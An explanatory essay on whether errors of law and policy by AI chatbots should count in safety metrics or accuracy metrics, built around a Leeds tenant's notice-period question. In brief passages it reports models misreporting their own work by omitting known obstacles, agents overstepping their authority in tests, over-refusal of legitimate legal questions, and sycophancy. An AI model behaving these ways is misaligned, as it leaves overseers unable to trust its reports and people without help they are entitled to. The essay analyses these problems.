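# Should factual errors about law and policy count as AI safety failures?

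## What legal errors by AI are, and what a safety metric measures

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions about law and government policy for lawyers, tenants, benefit claimants and voters. Some of the answers are wrong. A model may cite a case that doesn't exist, or state a rule that Parliament abolished a few months earlier. Developers and outside researchers test models and roughly sort the results into measures of capability and measures of safety, but they disagree about where errors of law and policy belong. The category a result is put in can affect whether anyone acts on it.

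Suppose that in July 2026 a tenant in Leeds asks a chatbot, "I've rented my flat for two years and my landlord wants to sell it. How much notice do I get?" The right answer is four months. *Grounds for possession*, the UK government's guidance for landlords, explains the rules that took effect in England on 1 May 2026. A private landlord who wants to sell must give that much notice before asking a court for possession, and cannot use this reason in the first twelve months of a tenancy. A chatbot could go wrong here in at least five ways.

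1. "Ten weeks, under section 12 of the Residential Notice Act 2021." There is no such Act. This is a fabricated citation: a reference to a case, statute or provision that does not exist.
2. "Four months, and an obvious slip in the date won't invalidate the notice: *Fernandez v McDonald* (2020) EWCA Civ 175." The period is right and so is the legal point, but the reference number belongs to *Pease v Carter*. *Fernandez v McDonald* is a different eviction case, from 2003.
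3. "Four months, but if there's any mistake in the date you can ignore the notice: *Pease v Carter*." The case is real and the name is correct, but the description is false. The landlord had typed 2017 for 2018, and the Court of Appeal, as Nearly Legal's *You know what I mean* (2020) explains, read the notice as a reasonable recipient would have understood it and let it stand. This is misrepresented authority: a real case or statute cited for something it does not say.
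4. "Two months, and he doesn't need a reason." That was the position for most tenancies under the old "section 21" procedure. MyLawyer's *Renters' Rights Act (England)* gives 30 April 2026 as the last day on which a landlord could serve such a notice, and the government's guidance for tenants, *Grounds for possession* (2026), confirms that the procedure is gone. This is outdated law: a rule once in force, stated as current after its repeal or amendment.
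5. "Six months." In Cardiff that would usually be right, because section 174 of the *Renting Homes (Wales) Act 2016* sets a six-month minimum for a landlord's notice on an ordinary rolling contract. Leeds is in England.

These errors would affect the tenant very differently. A tenant who believes the two-month answer may move out and start paying a higher rent elsewhere two months before the landlord could go to court. One who believes the six-month answer will be unprepared when the landlord applies after four. The misdescribed case could do the most harm if it led the tenant to ignore a valid notice, because a sale is a mandatory ground, so a landlord who proves it gets the possession order. The misnamed case would probably do no harm unless the tenant quoted it to a judge.

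*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts legal errors along similar lines, using real American court filings. In one filing, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. In another, an attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number belonging to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A third relied on *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a point about defamation that the opinion does not contain. The taxonomy also includes two finer errors, wrong page numbers and misquotations, which matter a good deal to a judge trying to find the passage but hardly at all to a tenant.

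Their scheme covers citations in briefs, so it has no category for repealed rules or another country's law. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026), which tests four commercial models on Ukrainian legal questions, lists both, along with logically invalid arguments and fabricated provisions. The fabricated provisions resemble the six non-existent decisions that a lawyer took from ChatGPT and filed in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case. The types can be hard to tell apart. Ovcharov could not determine whether one citation in the Ukrainian test was invented or referred to a repealed article.

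### Errors about policy

Much of what people need to know about government is in agency guidance, benefit tables and voting instructions rather than statutes or judgments, and officials can often change these without new legislation. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) collects 22,066 questions about this kind of information, with answers drawn from the UK government's website, and warns that the harm from a wrong or outdated answer is "likely invisible". That seems right, because if a chatbot wrongly tells someone they do not qualify for a payment and they never apply, no office has a record of the loss.

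Just as a model may give an English tenant a Welsh answer, it may give someone asking about benefits a figure from the wrong US state. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) examines this kind of error, including in the income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A wrong limit could discourage someone who is entitled to cover from applying, though the study measures only the models' answers, not their effect on applicants.

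British chatbot users face the same problem. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated policy as current. Errors about voting procedures carry an extra risk because a voter can't undo a missed deadline. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, published in August 2026, tested ChatGPT and Google AI on questions about registration, polling places and mail voting, and found that even accurate answers often failed to direct voters to the official source.

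### Hallucination, abstention, calibration and retrieval

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement produced by an AI model. Some hallucinations contradict text that the user supplied, as when the tenant pastes in a letter giving four months' notice and the model's summary gives two. Others involve no supplied text and contradict facts about the world, as with the Residential Notice Act 2021.

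*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly. An output is an intrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. The paper treats correctness about the world as a separate matter, called factuality. A model whose training ended in 2025, when section 21 was still in force, might give the tenant the two-month rule. That answer would be wrong, but it would not be a hallucination under this definition because it is consistent with the training data. Ovcharov counts outdated provisions as hallucinations, and this wider usage is more natural for the tenant, who has the same wrong answer either way.

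Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", when unsure. An example is "The rules changed recently and I'm not certain of the current period, so check the government's guidance." Over-refusal is the fault of declining a legitimate request that the system could have answered usefully, such as refusing to discuss eviction with the tenant at all because the model is not a lawyer.

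An experiment by Bang and colleagues shows how much abstention can affect a score. They asked 13 models, most of them from 2024, 5,000 short factual questions whose answers were on Wikipedia. Out of every hundred questions, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B refused about 57, got 32 right and got the remaining 11 or 12 wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused only 4, got 53 right and got 43 wrong. GPT-4o therefore gave many more correct answers than Llama, but also nearly four times as many false ones. Llama's refusals and GPT-4o's errors were both real faults, since the answers were almost certainly in the models' training data.

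Calibration is the match between the confidence a model attaches to its answers and how often those answers are right. A model that marks a hundred answers about housing law as "80% sure" is well calibrated if about eighty of them are correct. A calibrated model can still be wrong often, but its users have some idea of when to check.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question, and the model answers from them. For a question about possession, the model can take the notice period from the current guidance instead of relying on what it learned in training. Bang and colleagues point out that RAG and abstention fix different problems. RAG supplies knowledge the model lacked, while refusing to answer when uncertain prevents a false statement without adding any knowledge. RAG can still fail if the software fetches the wrong document. If it fetches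 the Welsh Act, the model can report it accurately and still give the tenant in Leeds the wrong answer.

### Accuracy metrics and safety metrics

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare models. An example would be five hundred questions about tenancy with an answer key. An accuracy metric measures how often a system's answers are correct, which for this benchmark might be the percentage that match the key.

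A safety metric is supposed to measure how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. An accuracy score can be a poor guide to both. If the answer key contained only the notice period, the chatbot would get full marks for the misdescribed case because it said four months, even though that answer could lose the tenant the flat. A stricter key that also checked citations would fail the misdescribed case and the misnamed one equally, though only the first is dangerous. To turn either score into a safety metric, someone has to work out what the person asking would do next and how much that would harm them.

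Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* reports both an accuracy figure and one much closer to a safety figure for seven AI platforms in the run-up to the US midterms of November 2026. In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% got a fact wrong or gave one that was out of date. A smaller share, 5.9%, might have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or leave out a required step. The second figure is still based on a judgment that an answer could mislead, and nobody counted voters who actually stayed home.

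How a developer classes a bad result affects what happens next. When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a document reporting the model's tests and risks. A result classed as a safety problem goes to the people who review risks and can delay the release, while one classed as an accuracy problem is more likely to become a target for the next version. The label also changes what the public hears, since the same model could be described as "unsafe" or as "right 86% of the time". It can affect outside scrutiny too. Full Fact cites a call by the head of Microsoft AI for independent auditors to verify that AI companies' systems are safe. It offers its own test, which scores factuality and timeliness among other things, as part of the independent scrutiny that is missing. Full Fact therefore treats accuracy about public information as something a safety audit should cover,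 which is disputed.

### The four positions

The main positions on where legal and policy errors belong are these:

- Safety metrics should count the errors, because people who rely on them can lose homes, money and court cases.
- Developers should report the errors in a separate accuracy metric, because they mostly show how capable a model is, and mixing capability into a safety score makes the score hard to interpret.
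- Safety metrics should count false confidence only, so that a wrong rule stated as certain counts against a model and an honest "I don't know" does not.
- Responsibility lies with the user and the deployed system, meaning the lawyer who files an unchecked brief and the product that put the answer in front of them, so a score for the model alone looks in the wrong place.

Whether these errors should count as safety failures depends in large part on whether they become rarer as models improve. If they do, ordinary competition may be enough to fix them, and safety staff can spend their time on problems that get worse with capability. The evidence is mixed. In tests by the States United Democracy Center, error rates fell from 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google AI to zero between two rounds, but Liu and colleagues found no steady decline in false case citations across eight generations of ChatGPT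 models.

Legal errors also differ in how much harm they do and who bears it. A law firm can look up every case in a commercial database, but self-represented litigants, people who conduct a court case without a lawyer, usually have no such access. Liu and colleagues note that these litigants are often unaware that AI can make up a case. When nobody checks before filing, the other side's lawyers and the court have to do it. An average error rate doesn't reflect these differences, because it gives the same weight to a mistake that a solicitor catches in two minutes and one that a tenant acts on.

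A safety score also needs an answer key that people can trust, which is hard to write for legal questions because the right answer can depend on facts the question leaves out. If the tenant had not given the landlord's reason, the right answer could have been four months for a sale, four weeks for rent arrears or two weeks for a breach of the tenancy agreement. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) documents a worse case in ShARC, a benchmark that tests whether models can apply written rules. In two of its records, the model sees the same benefit policy, facts and question, "Do I qualify for this benefit program?" The answer key for one record is a follow-up question about whether the applicant is Native American. For the other it is "No", based on evidence that the model never sees, so a model that answers consistently cannot get both right.

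Finally, the positions differ over what each scoring scheme rewards. A score that counts only correct answers rewards guessing, since a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. If only false statements count, a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score. Refusals also harm people, and they may not be spread evenly. Innovating for the Public Good compared the same voting questions in English and Spanish, and found that 14% of the English ones ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, against 32% of the Spanish ones.

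## The case for counting legal errors as safety failures

The case for putting legal errors in a safety metric starts from what safety work is for. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. AI safety is the work of preventing harm from AI systems.
2. Wrong statements of law and policy can cost people their homes, benefits, liberty or votes.
3. People who rely on such a statement often cannot tell that it is wrong until it is too late.
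4. If a system can do serious harm that people cannot guard against, preventing that harm is part of making the system safe.
5. So a serious error of law or policy is a safety failure, and a safety metric should count it.

The first step follows the definition in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which describes AI safety as the "endeavor dedicated to preventing or mitigating harms from AI systems". This definition covers harms as different in scale as an eviction and a bioweapon attack. People who use "AI safety" only for catastrophes would reject this step.

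*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which describes a benchmark from a consortium of companies and universities, distinguishes harms from hazards. A harm is an event in which people lose something of value, and a hazard is a source or situation with the potential to cause one. A chatbot that gives the tenant in Leeds the wrong notice period has created a hazard, even if the tenant checks the government's guidance and comes to no harm. Safety tests mostly look for hazards, so supporters of the argument can count the wrong answer as a safety failure even if no one is evicted.

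For the second step, a case with no AI in it shows how much can depend on one number. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), an American prisoner had fourteen days to file an appeal. The judge's order mistakenly gave him seventeen, and he filed on the sixteenth day. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that he was too late.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides some indirect evidence for the third step. OpenAI used an AI grader with web access to look for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, then had people assess the same claims independently. The two agreed 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. These people knew they were supposed to check the claims, whereas a tenant reading a confident answer has less reason to do so. The conversations were general, though, and legal errors may be easier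 or harder to spot.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Product safety works roughly this way, since a manufacturer is responsible for faulty wiring that a buyer can't see. But lawyers can check a chatbot's citations, and courts sanction those who don't. The argument is therefore much stronger for tenants and benefit claimants than for lawyers.

### Harms outside court

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions. The news site The Markup tested it and published the results in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The chatbot said that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. All three were illegal. In each case the loss would fall mainly on someone who had never used the chatbot, such as a waiter whose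 boss had asked it about tips, so telling users to check its answers does little to protect that person.

Wrong information about elections can spread in a similar way. In July 2024, after President Biden withdrew from the election, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly told users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states. Five state election chiefs complained in an open letter to Elon Musk, X's owner, that the false answer had stayed up for more than a week and reached millions of people through reposts. X later changed Grok to direct people with election questions to an official voting website.

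In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte produced a report for the Australian government on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte repaid part of its fee of about A$440,000 and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that its staff had used a GPT-4o model. The department that commissioned the report said the recommendations had not changed.

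These incidents show that AI-generated errors about law and policy reach the public through official or widely read channels. They are weaker evidence that anyone was harmed. The Markup did not identify a worker who had lost tips because of the chatbot, nobody counted the voters Grok had discouraged, and the invented references in Australia took up the government's time and embarrassed it but did not deprive a claimant of a payment. Such losses may go unrecorded, like unclaimed benefits, but the size of the harm is then largely a guess.

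### Agents that have to obey the law

An AI agent, which can send emails, fill in forms and make payments, may act on its own legal mistake, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse seriously illegal actions even when the person in charge orders them. If that is a safety requirement, knowledge of the law seems to be one too, because an agent cannot reliably follow a rule it does not know.

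Suppose a landlord in Leeds tells an AI agent, "Get the flat empty by the autumn, and keep it legal." The agent learned the old section 21 procedure in training, so it emails the tenant a two-month notice that gives no reason. It has tried to obey both instructions, but the notice is invalid, and the tenant may move out anyway.

Products that could make this mistake are already on sale. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that handle recurring work by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave a dot a series of related tasks and checked whether it stayed within its authority throughout. Testers flagged moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten, but found no severe breaches. The dots had to infer their limits from business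 records, earlier decisions, context, common sense and OpenAI's policy on when to ask for confirmation. The law is not on that list, so an agent could pass the test and still send the tenant an invalid notice.

The argument from agents applies only to laws that govern what the agent itself does. A chatbot that misstates a notice period usually breaks no law by doing so. The argument also doesn't require an agent to memorize the law. An agent that looks up the current rule before sending a notice would be safer than one that remembers more law but never checks. The natural safety test would be to give agents tasks with legal limits and see whether they find and respect those limits, rather than to quiz them on statutes.

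### How lists of AI risks classify legal errors

Researchers have treated false legal information as a risk since before ChatGPT. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, described 21 risks, including material harm from false or poor information, particularly in sensitive fields such as medicine and law. For example, someone given wrong advice about which drugs or weapons are legal to own could commit a crime without meaning to. They traced the problem to training, which teaches a model which text is likely, even though likely text can be false.

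Later lists of AI risks kept the idea under other names. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included "confabulation" in its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, using the term for false content that a system states confidently and that may mislead people. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discussed such errors as reliability issues, which it grouped with bias and loss of control under the heading of malfunctions.

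MLCommons went further and built tests. For the 2024 version, Vidgen and colleagues sorted hazards into 13 categories and wrote 43,090 test prompts for seven of them. "Specialized advice", which includes legal advice, was one of the six categories without tests. The next full version, AILuminate v1.0 (2025), included tests for this category, covering election, financial, health and legal advice.

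The category may not measure accuracy, which would weaken its support for the argument. Meta trained Llama Guard 3, a filter that flags unsafe chatbot responses, on categories from MLCommons. Its definition covers responses that contain "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", whether or not the advice is true. Read literally, it would flag a chatbot that correctly told the tenant, "You have four months, so don't move out yet", but might pass a general summary of housing law that gave the wrong notice period. A developer could do well on such a test by making its chatbot refuse legal questions.

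The risk lists also have a broader purpose than a safety score. Weidinger and colleagues included the environmental harm from running language models, but few people would want a chatbot's electricity use to count toward its safety rating. Experts listed an error as a risk because they thought it could do harm, and whether to include it in a particular score is a separate decision.

### What OpenAI reports in its system cards

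OpenAI's practice gives the argument some support from inside the industry. In August 2025 it reported GPT-5's hallucinations in a chapter called "Observed Safety Challenges and Evaluations", along with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and requests for banned content. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, the share of factual claims containing an error was 26% lower for GPT-5's fast model than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for its reasoning model than for o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. OpenAI also measured severity in a simple way, by counting responses with at least one *major* error. The fast model produced 44% fewer of these than GPT-4o, and the reasoning model produced 78% fewer than o3.

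The same card has a good example of how a model can become safer without becoming more accurate. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong without web access. The small GPT-5 reasoning model got 22% right and only 26% wrong, apparently because it left about half the questions unanswered. An accuracy metric would rank the newer model slightly lower. But if every wrong answer could mislead someone, the newer model would create about a third as many hazards, though it would also leave people without an answer far more often.

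GPT-6 Astra's card, published on 3 September 2026, has a separate section on hallucinations between those on health and alignment. OpenAI gave the new model ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, then measured how often its responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. The company found that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the clearest gains at the fastest settings. OpenAI gave no separate result for legal questions.

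A sample like this poorly suits the harm argument, which is mostly about errors that people don't notice. A tenant who believes the two-month answer has no reason to flag it, so the conversation never enters the test. Lawyers who look up a case and find nothing can easily report it, so fabricated citations may be better represented than outdated rules. The GPT-5 test avoided this problem by having a grader search typical conversations for errors. The two measures in Astra's hallucination test also don't distinguish major errors from minor ones.

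Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained more generally in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

OpenAI has kept the hallucination section in later system cards, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers two cheaper models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of Astra's launch, and none of them is about hallucination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, sets out the seven highlights of OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and none of those is about hallucination either. One is that the new models more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. OpenAI thus gave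 more prominence to misleading reports about the model's work than to false statements about the world.

OpenAI also uses factual accuracy in its marketing. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists "Factuality" between professional work and coding as an area where the new models do better. The company evidently sees the same improvement as both a safety result and a selling point, so its practice does not settle whether legal errors count as safety failures.

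Medicine may be the better precedent. The Astra card has a section on health, where OpenAI reports scores on HealthBench, which it describes as an evaluation of "health performance and safety". Astra scored 64.7 on the version for clinicians, against 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore already publishes a score that combines competence and safety in one field where bad advice can cause serious harm. The card has no comparable section on law, and a supporter of the argument could reasonably ask why OpenAI doesn't treat a wrong appeal deadline the way it treats a wrong dose.

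### Measuring severity and likelihood

A safety metric that includes legal errors needs a way to tell the dangerous ones from the rest. Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks have no such method. Of the 210 they reviewed, 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 relied on their authors' judgment or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

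They propose borrowing from safety engineering, where risk is severity multiplied by likelihood. For a legal answer, it helps to split the likelihood in two:

*expected loss per answer = chance the answer is wrong × chance a wrong answer does harm × size of the loss*

This example uses two errors, a wrong deadline for filing a claim and a wrong page number in a citation, with invented figures to show the method.

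| Error | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that do harm | Loss each time | Expected loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing deadline | 1% | 10% | £5,000 | £5.00 |
| Page number | 10% | 100% | £5 | £0.50 |

The £5,000 is the value of a claim lost by filing late, and the £5 is the value of the ten minutes a reader spends finding the right page. On these figures, wrong deadlines are ten times more dangerous than wrong page numbers, even though the page numbers look ten times worse on an accuracy metric.

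The direction of the error also matters. Someone told that the deadline is a week earlier than it really is has to hurry, but someone told it is a week later may lose the claim. Scoring both answers as wrong would hide most of this difference in risk.

The result depends heavily on the middle column, the figure researchers know least about. If only 1% of people with a wrong deadline were harmed, perhaps because most checked it with the court, the expected loss would fall to 50p and the two errors would be equally risky. This figure would have to come from research on what people do after they get an answer, because testing the model alone cannot measure it.

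Yu and colleagues recommend combining a model's failure rate with data on how often a situation comes up in practice. They calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they create in use. A chatbot on a housing charity's website and one inside a coding tool might make legal errors equally often, but tenants would see far more of them on the charity's site.

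They also want researchers to treat familiar machine-learning faults as safety concerns, such as distribution shift (when a model is given data unlike its training data), bias introduced by the people who label data, and test questions that leak into training. They don't list hallucination, but outdated law resembles distribution shift because Parliament changes the rules after the model has learned the old ones. Yu and colleagues include differential harm to vulnerable people among the well-documented problems that safety benchmarks seldom detect. Legal errors can also cause this kind of harm, since the people least able to check an answer often have the most to lose from it.

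### Would every error become a safety failure?

The obvious objection is that almost any false statement could hurt someone. A wrong train time might make a person miss a job interview, and a wrong oven temperature might give a family food poisoning. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that misinformation can do harm even in fields that seem harmless, such as weather forecasting. If the potential for harm is enough to make an error a safety failure, a safety metric would have to include every factual question, and it would become an accuracy metric labelled as a safety metric. Developers could then present ordinary gains in knowledge as progress on safety, a practice known as safetywashing.

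Limiting the metric to certain subjects, such as law and medicine, doesn't work very well as a reply. It would still count errors that hardly ever hurt anyone, such as a wrong page number in a legal citation. It would also miss some that can kill, such as a wrong answer about whether a mushroom is edible, which isn't about law or, strictly, about medicine.

A severity threshold works better because the metric would count an error only if a person who relied on it could foreseeably suffer a serious loss, such as a home, a large sum of money, their liberty or a vote. It gives mostly sensible results for the five wrong answers in the case of the tenant in Leeds. Four would count, because each could lead the tenant to leave too early or to be unprepared in court. The fifth, which gave the correct notice period but the wrong case name, would not count.

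That last result may surprise people who associate legal AI with invented cases. If the advice is otherwise right, a fabricated citation probably does a tenant no harm. But a self-represented litigant who puts the same citation in a court filing can lose credibility or money. The severity of an error depends on who is asking and what they plan to do, as well as on the answer itself. A benchmark can account for this by specifying the user. Vidgen and colleagues already write tests for typical, malicious and vulnerable users, and a legal benchmark could add a tenant who has a hearing on Friday and no lawyer.

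Thresholds have been tried on a small scale. In Innovating for the Public Good's test, the number of voting answers that could have caused someone to lose their vote was less than half the number that contained a factual error. Quite a few answers still met the stricter standard, so a threshold seems workable, at least in this field.

A safety metric that counted only errors that could seriously harm an individual would miss harms that are small for each person but large in total. If a chatbot understated a benefit by £3 a week and 200,000 people claimed too little as a result, they would lose about £31 million a year in total. Multiplying severity by likelihood would capture this harm, but if the metric gave weight to every error, even trivial ones, it would become a measure of general accuracy. A reasonable compromise is to include only questions where a wrong answer could seriously harm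 one person or moderately harm a great many, and then weight the errors within that set.

This answers the objection but narrows the claim. Only serious legal errors would count as safety failures, while wrong page numbers and most misnamed cases would stay in the accuracy metric. Serious errors in other subjects would have to count on the same terms.

Someone would still have to decide which errors are serious, and existing legal rules help only partly. When Parliament cut civil legal aid in England and Wales in 2012, it kept funding for people at risk of losing their homes but withdrew it from most disputes over welfare benefits. A benchmark that used the same division would count the tenant's wrong notice period and ignore most wrong answers about benefits, including some that could leave a family without enough money for food. Yu and colleagues ask benchmark authors to state whose values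 their judgments of harm reflect, and a severity scale for legal errors would need such a statement.

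## The case for keeping them in a separate accuracy measure

Suppose a developer trains a larger model on more data, and its score on a test of housing law rises from 70% to 85%. The model also gets better at chemistry, tax and French, because models tend to improve at most things when developers spend more on training them. If the housing test counts toward a safety score, the developer can now announce that its model is safer, even though its safety staff had nothing to do with the improvement.

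Supporters of a separate accuracy metric think that announcement would mislead people. They see knowledge of the law as a capability, like knowledge of chemistry, that developers already have a commercial reason to improve. Law firms and banks want models that get the rules right, and OpenAI advertises the factuality of its new models. Safety work is supposed to achieve what ordinary competition would not. If a score rises with every larger model, it can't show whether anyone did that work, and developers get credit for progress they would have made anyway.

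Someone can support a separate accuracy measure and still accept that the tenant in Leeds could lose their home because of a wrong notice period. They can also want developers to publish how often their models make such errors. The dispute is over whether to report that error rate as a measure of safety or of accuracy, and what people should conclude when it improves.

### The safetywashing study

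The best evidence for this view comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, studied how many safety benchmarks mainly measure general ability.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K (school maths problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). They put the scores in a grid with a row per model and a column per benchmark. Then they rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate just because its scores were more spread out.

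Next they ran a principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. This combination, the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. In other words, a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. The researchers used it to give each model a single number:

*capabilities score = sum over all benchmarks of (weight of the benchmark × the model's rescaled score on it)*

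Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, after reversing some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant safer. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if they are identical, around zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They call the result the capabilities correlation.

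To judge what counts as high, they point out that scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
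|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers are the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Its decisions differ little between social groups | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts meant to get round its safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
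| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

TruthfulQA is the closest of these to a test of legal errors. Its 817 questions invite the model to repeat common false beliefs. A chatbot would make a similar error if it told a tenant that landlords never need a reason to evict. Researchers often use TruthfulQA to study truthfulness and deception, but models' scores on it correlated with general ability about as strongly as SAT maths scores do with ACT maths scores, and just as strongly with the amount of computing used in training (83.1%). Ren and colleagues conclude that it seems to be "a rebrand for accuracy" for chat models.

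A benchmark of legal questions might well behave the same way. MMLU, one of the twelve tests that define the capabilities score, includes questions on professional law, so a safety benchmark on the same subject would partly repeat it.

The negative figures mean that stronger models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a biological weapon. Yu and colleagues use a similar example to explain how safety benchmarks differ from ordinary ones. GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons. Legal knowledge and weapons knowledge probably grow together, so a merged score could rise because a model knew more law, even as its weapons knowledge made it more dangerous.

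Ren and colleagues also give an example of a developer using the wrong test. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has some questions that leave out the information needed to answer them and others that supply it. The BBQ paper included the complete questions for comparison, and results on them had a capabilities correlation of 76.8%. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those results as a safety metric. If a large company will do this against the BBQ paper's stated advice, a developer might also present a better bar exam score as a safety improvement.

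Supporters of the argument should take the study's limits seriously. Its authors say that a low correlation with capabilities does not make a benchmark good. A safety test that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation close to zero, but it would measure nothing. The method can help identify tests that mostly measure capability, but someone still has to check that the remaining tests measure a real danger.

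The paper also cautions against the kind of reasoning that begins this argument. It lists the claim that truthfulness is just another word for accuracy among "dubious intuitive arguments", because equally plausible arguments can point the other way. It recommends measuring the correlation for each benchmark, but doesn't include a measurement for one devoted to legal questions, so that correlation is a prediction, though a reasonable one.

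### Why two measures of calibration disagree

The study's calibration results separate knowing the answer from knowing how likely the answer is to be right. Ren and colleagues used two common measures, and lower is better on both. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error measures only the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcomes. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score but only 20.1% for RMS calibration error. Image-recognition models showed almost the same split, with 98.5% for the Brier score and 15.2% for RMS calibration error.

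The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two parts:

*Brier score = calibration term + refinement term*

The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term is the average of *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. This term shrinks as a model approaches perfect accuracy, whether or not its confidence is well calibrated.

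Two hypothetical models answer questions about notice periods. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model B assigns 80% confidence and is right 95% of the time, so its confidence is 15 percentage points too low.

| | RMS calibration error | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
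| Model B | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.07 |

Model A has the better RMS calibration error, but Model B has a much better Brier score because it answers more legal questions correctly. A developer that used the Brier score to compare different models could therefore report better "calibration" after only making its model more accurate. The Brier score is still a sensible way to compare two calibration methods on the same model.

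A safety metric for legal answers could therefore include how well a model's confidence matches its results and leave the correctness of the answers to a separate accuracy metric. Calling the safety metric "calibration" would not guarantee this separation, because the formula determines whether it mostly measures that match or the correctness of the answers.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in the 2024 study are now very old, and the pattern may not have lasted. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They compared results on benchmarks for AI agents with results on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one of the agent benchmarks, R-Judge, the model reads a record of what an agent did and decides whether those actions were unsafe.

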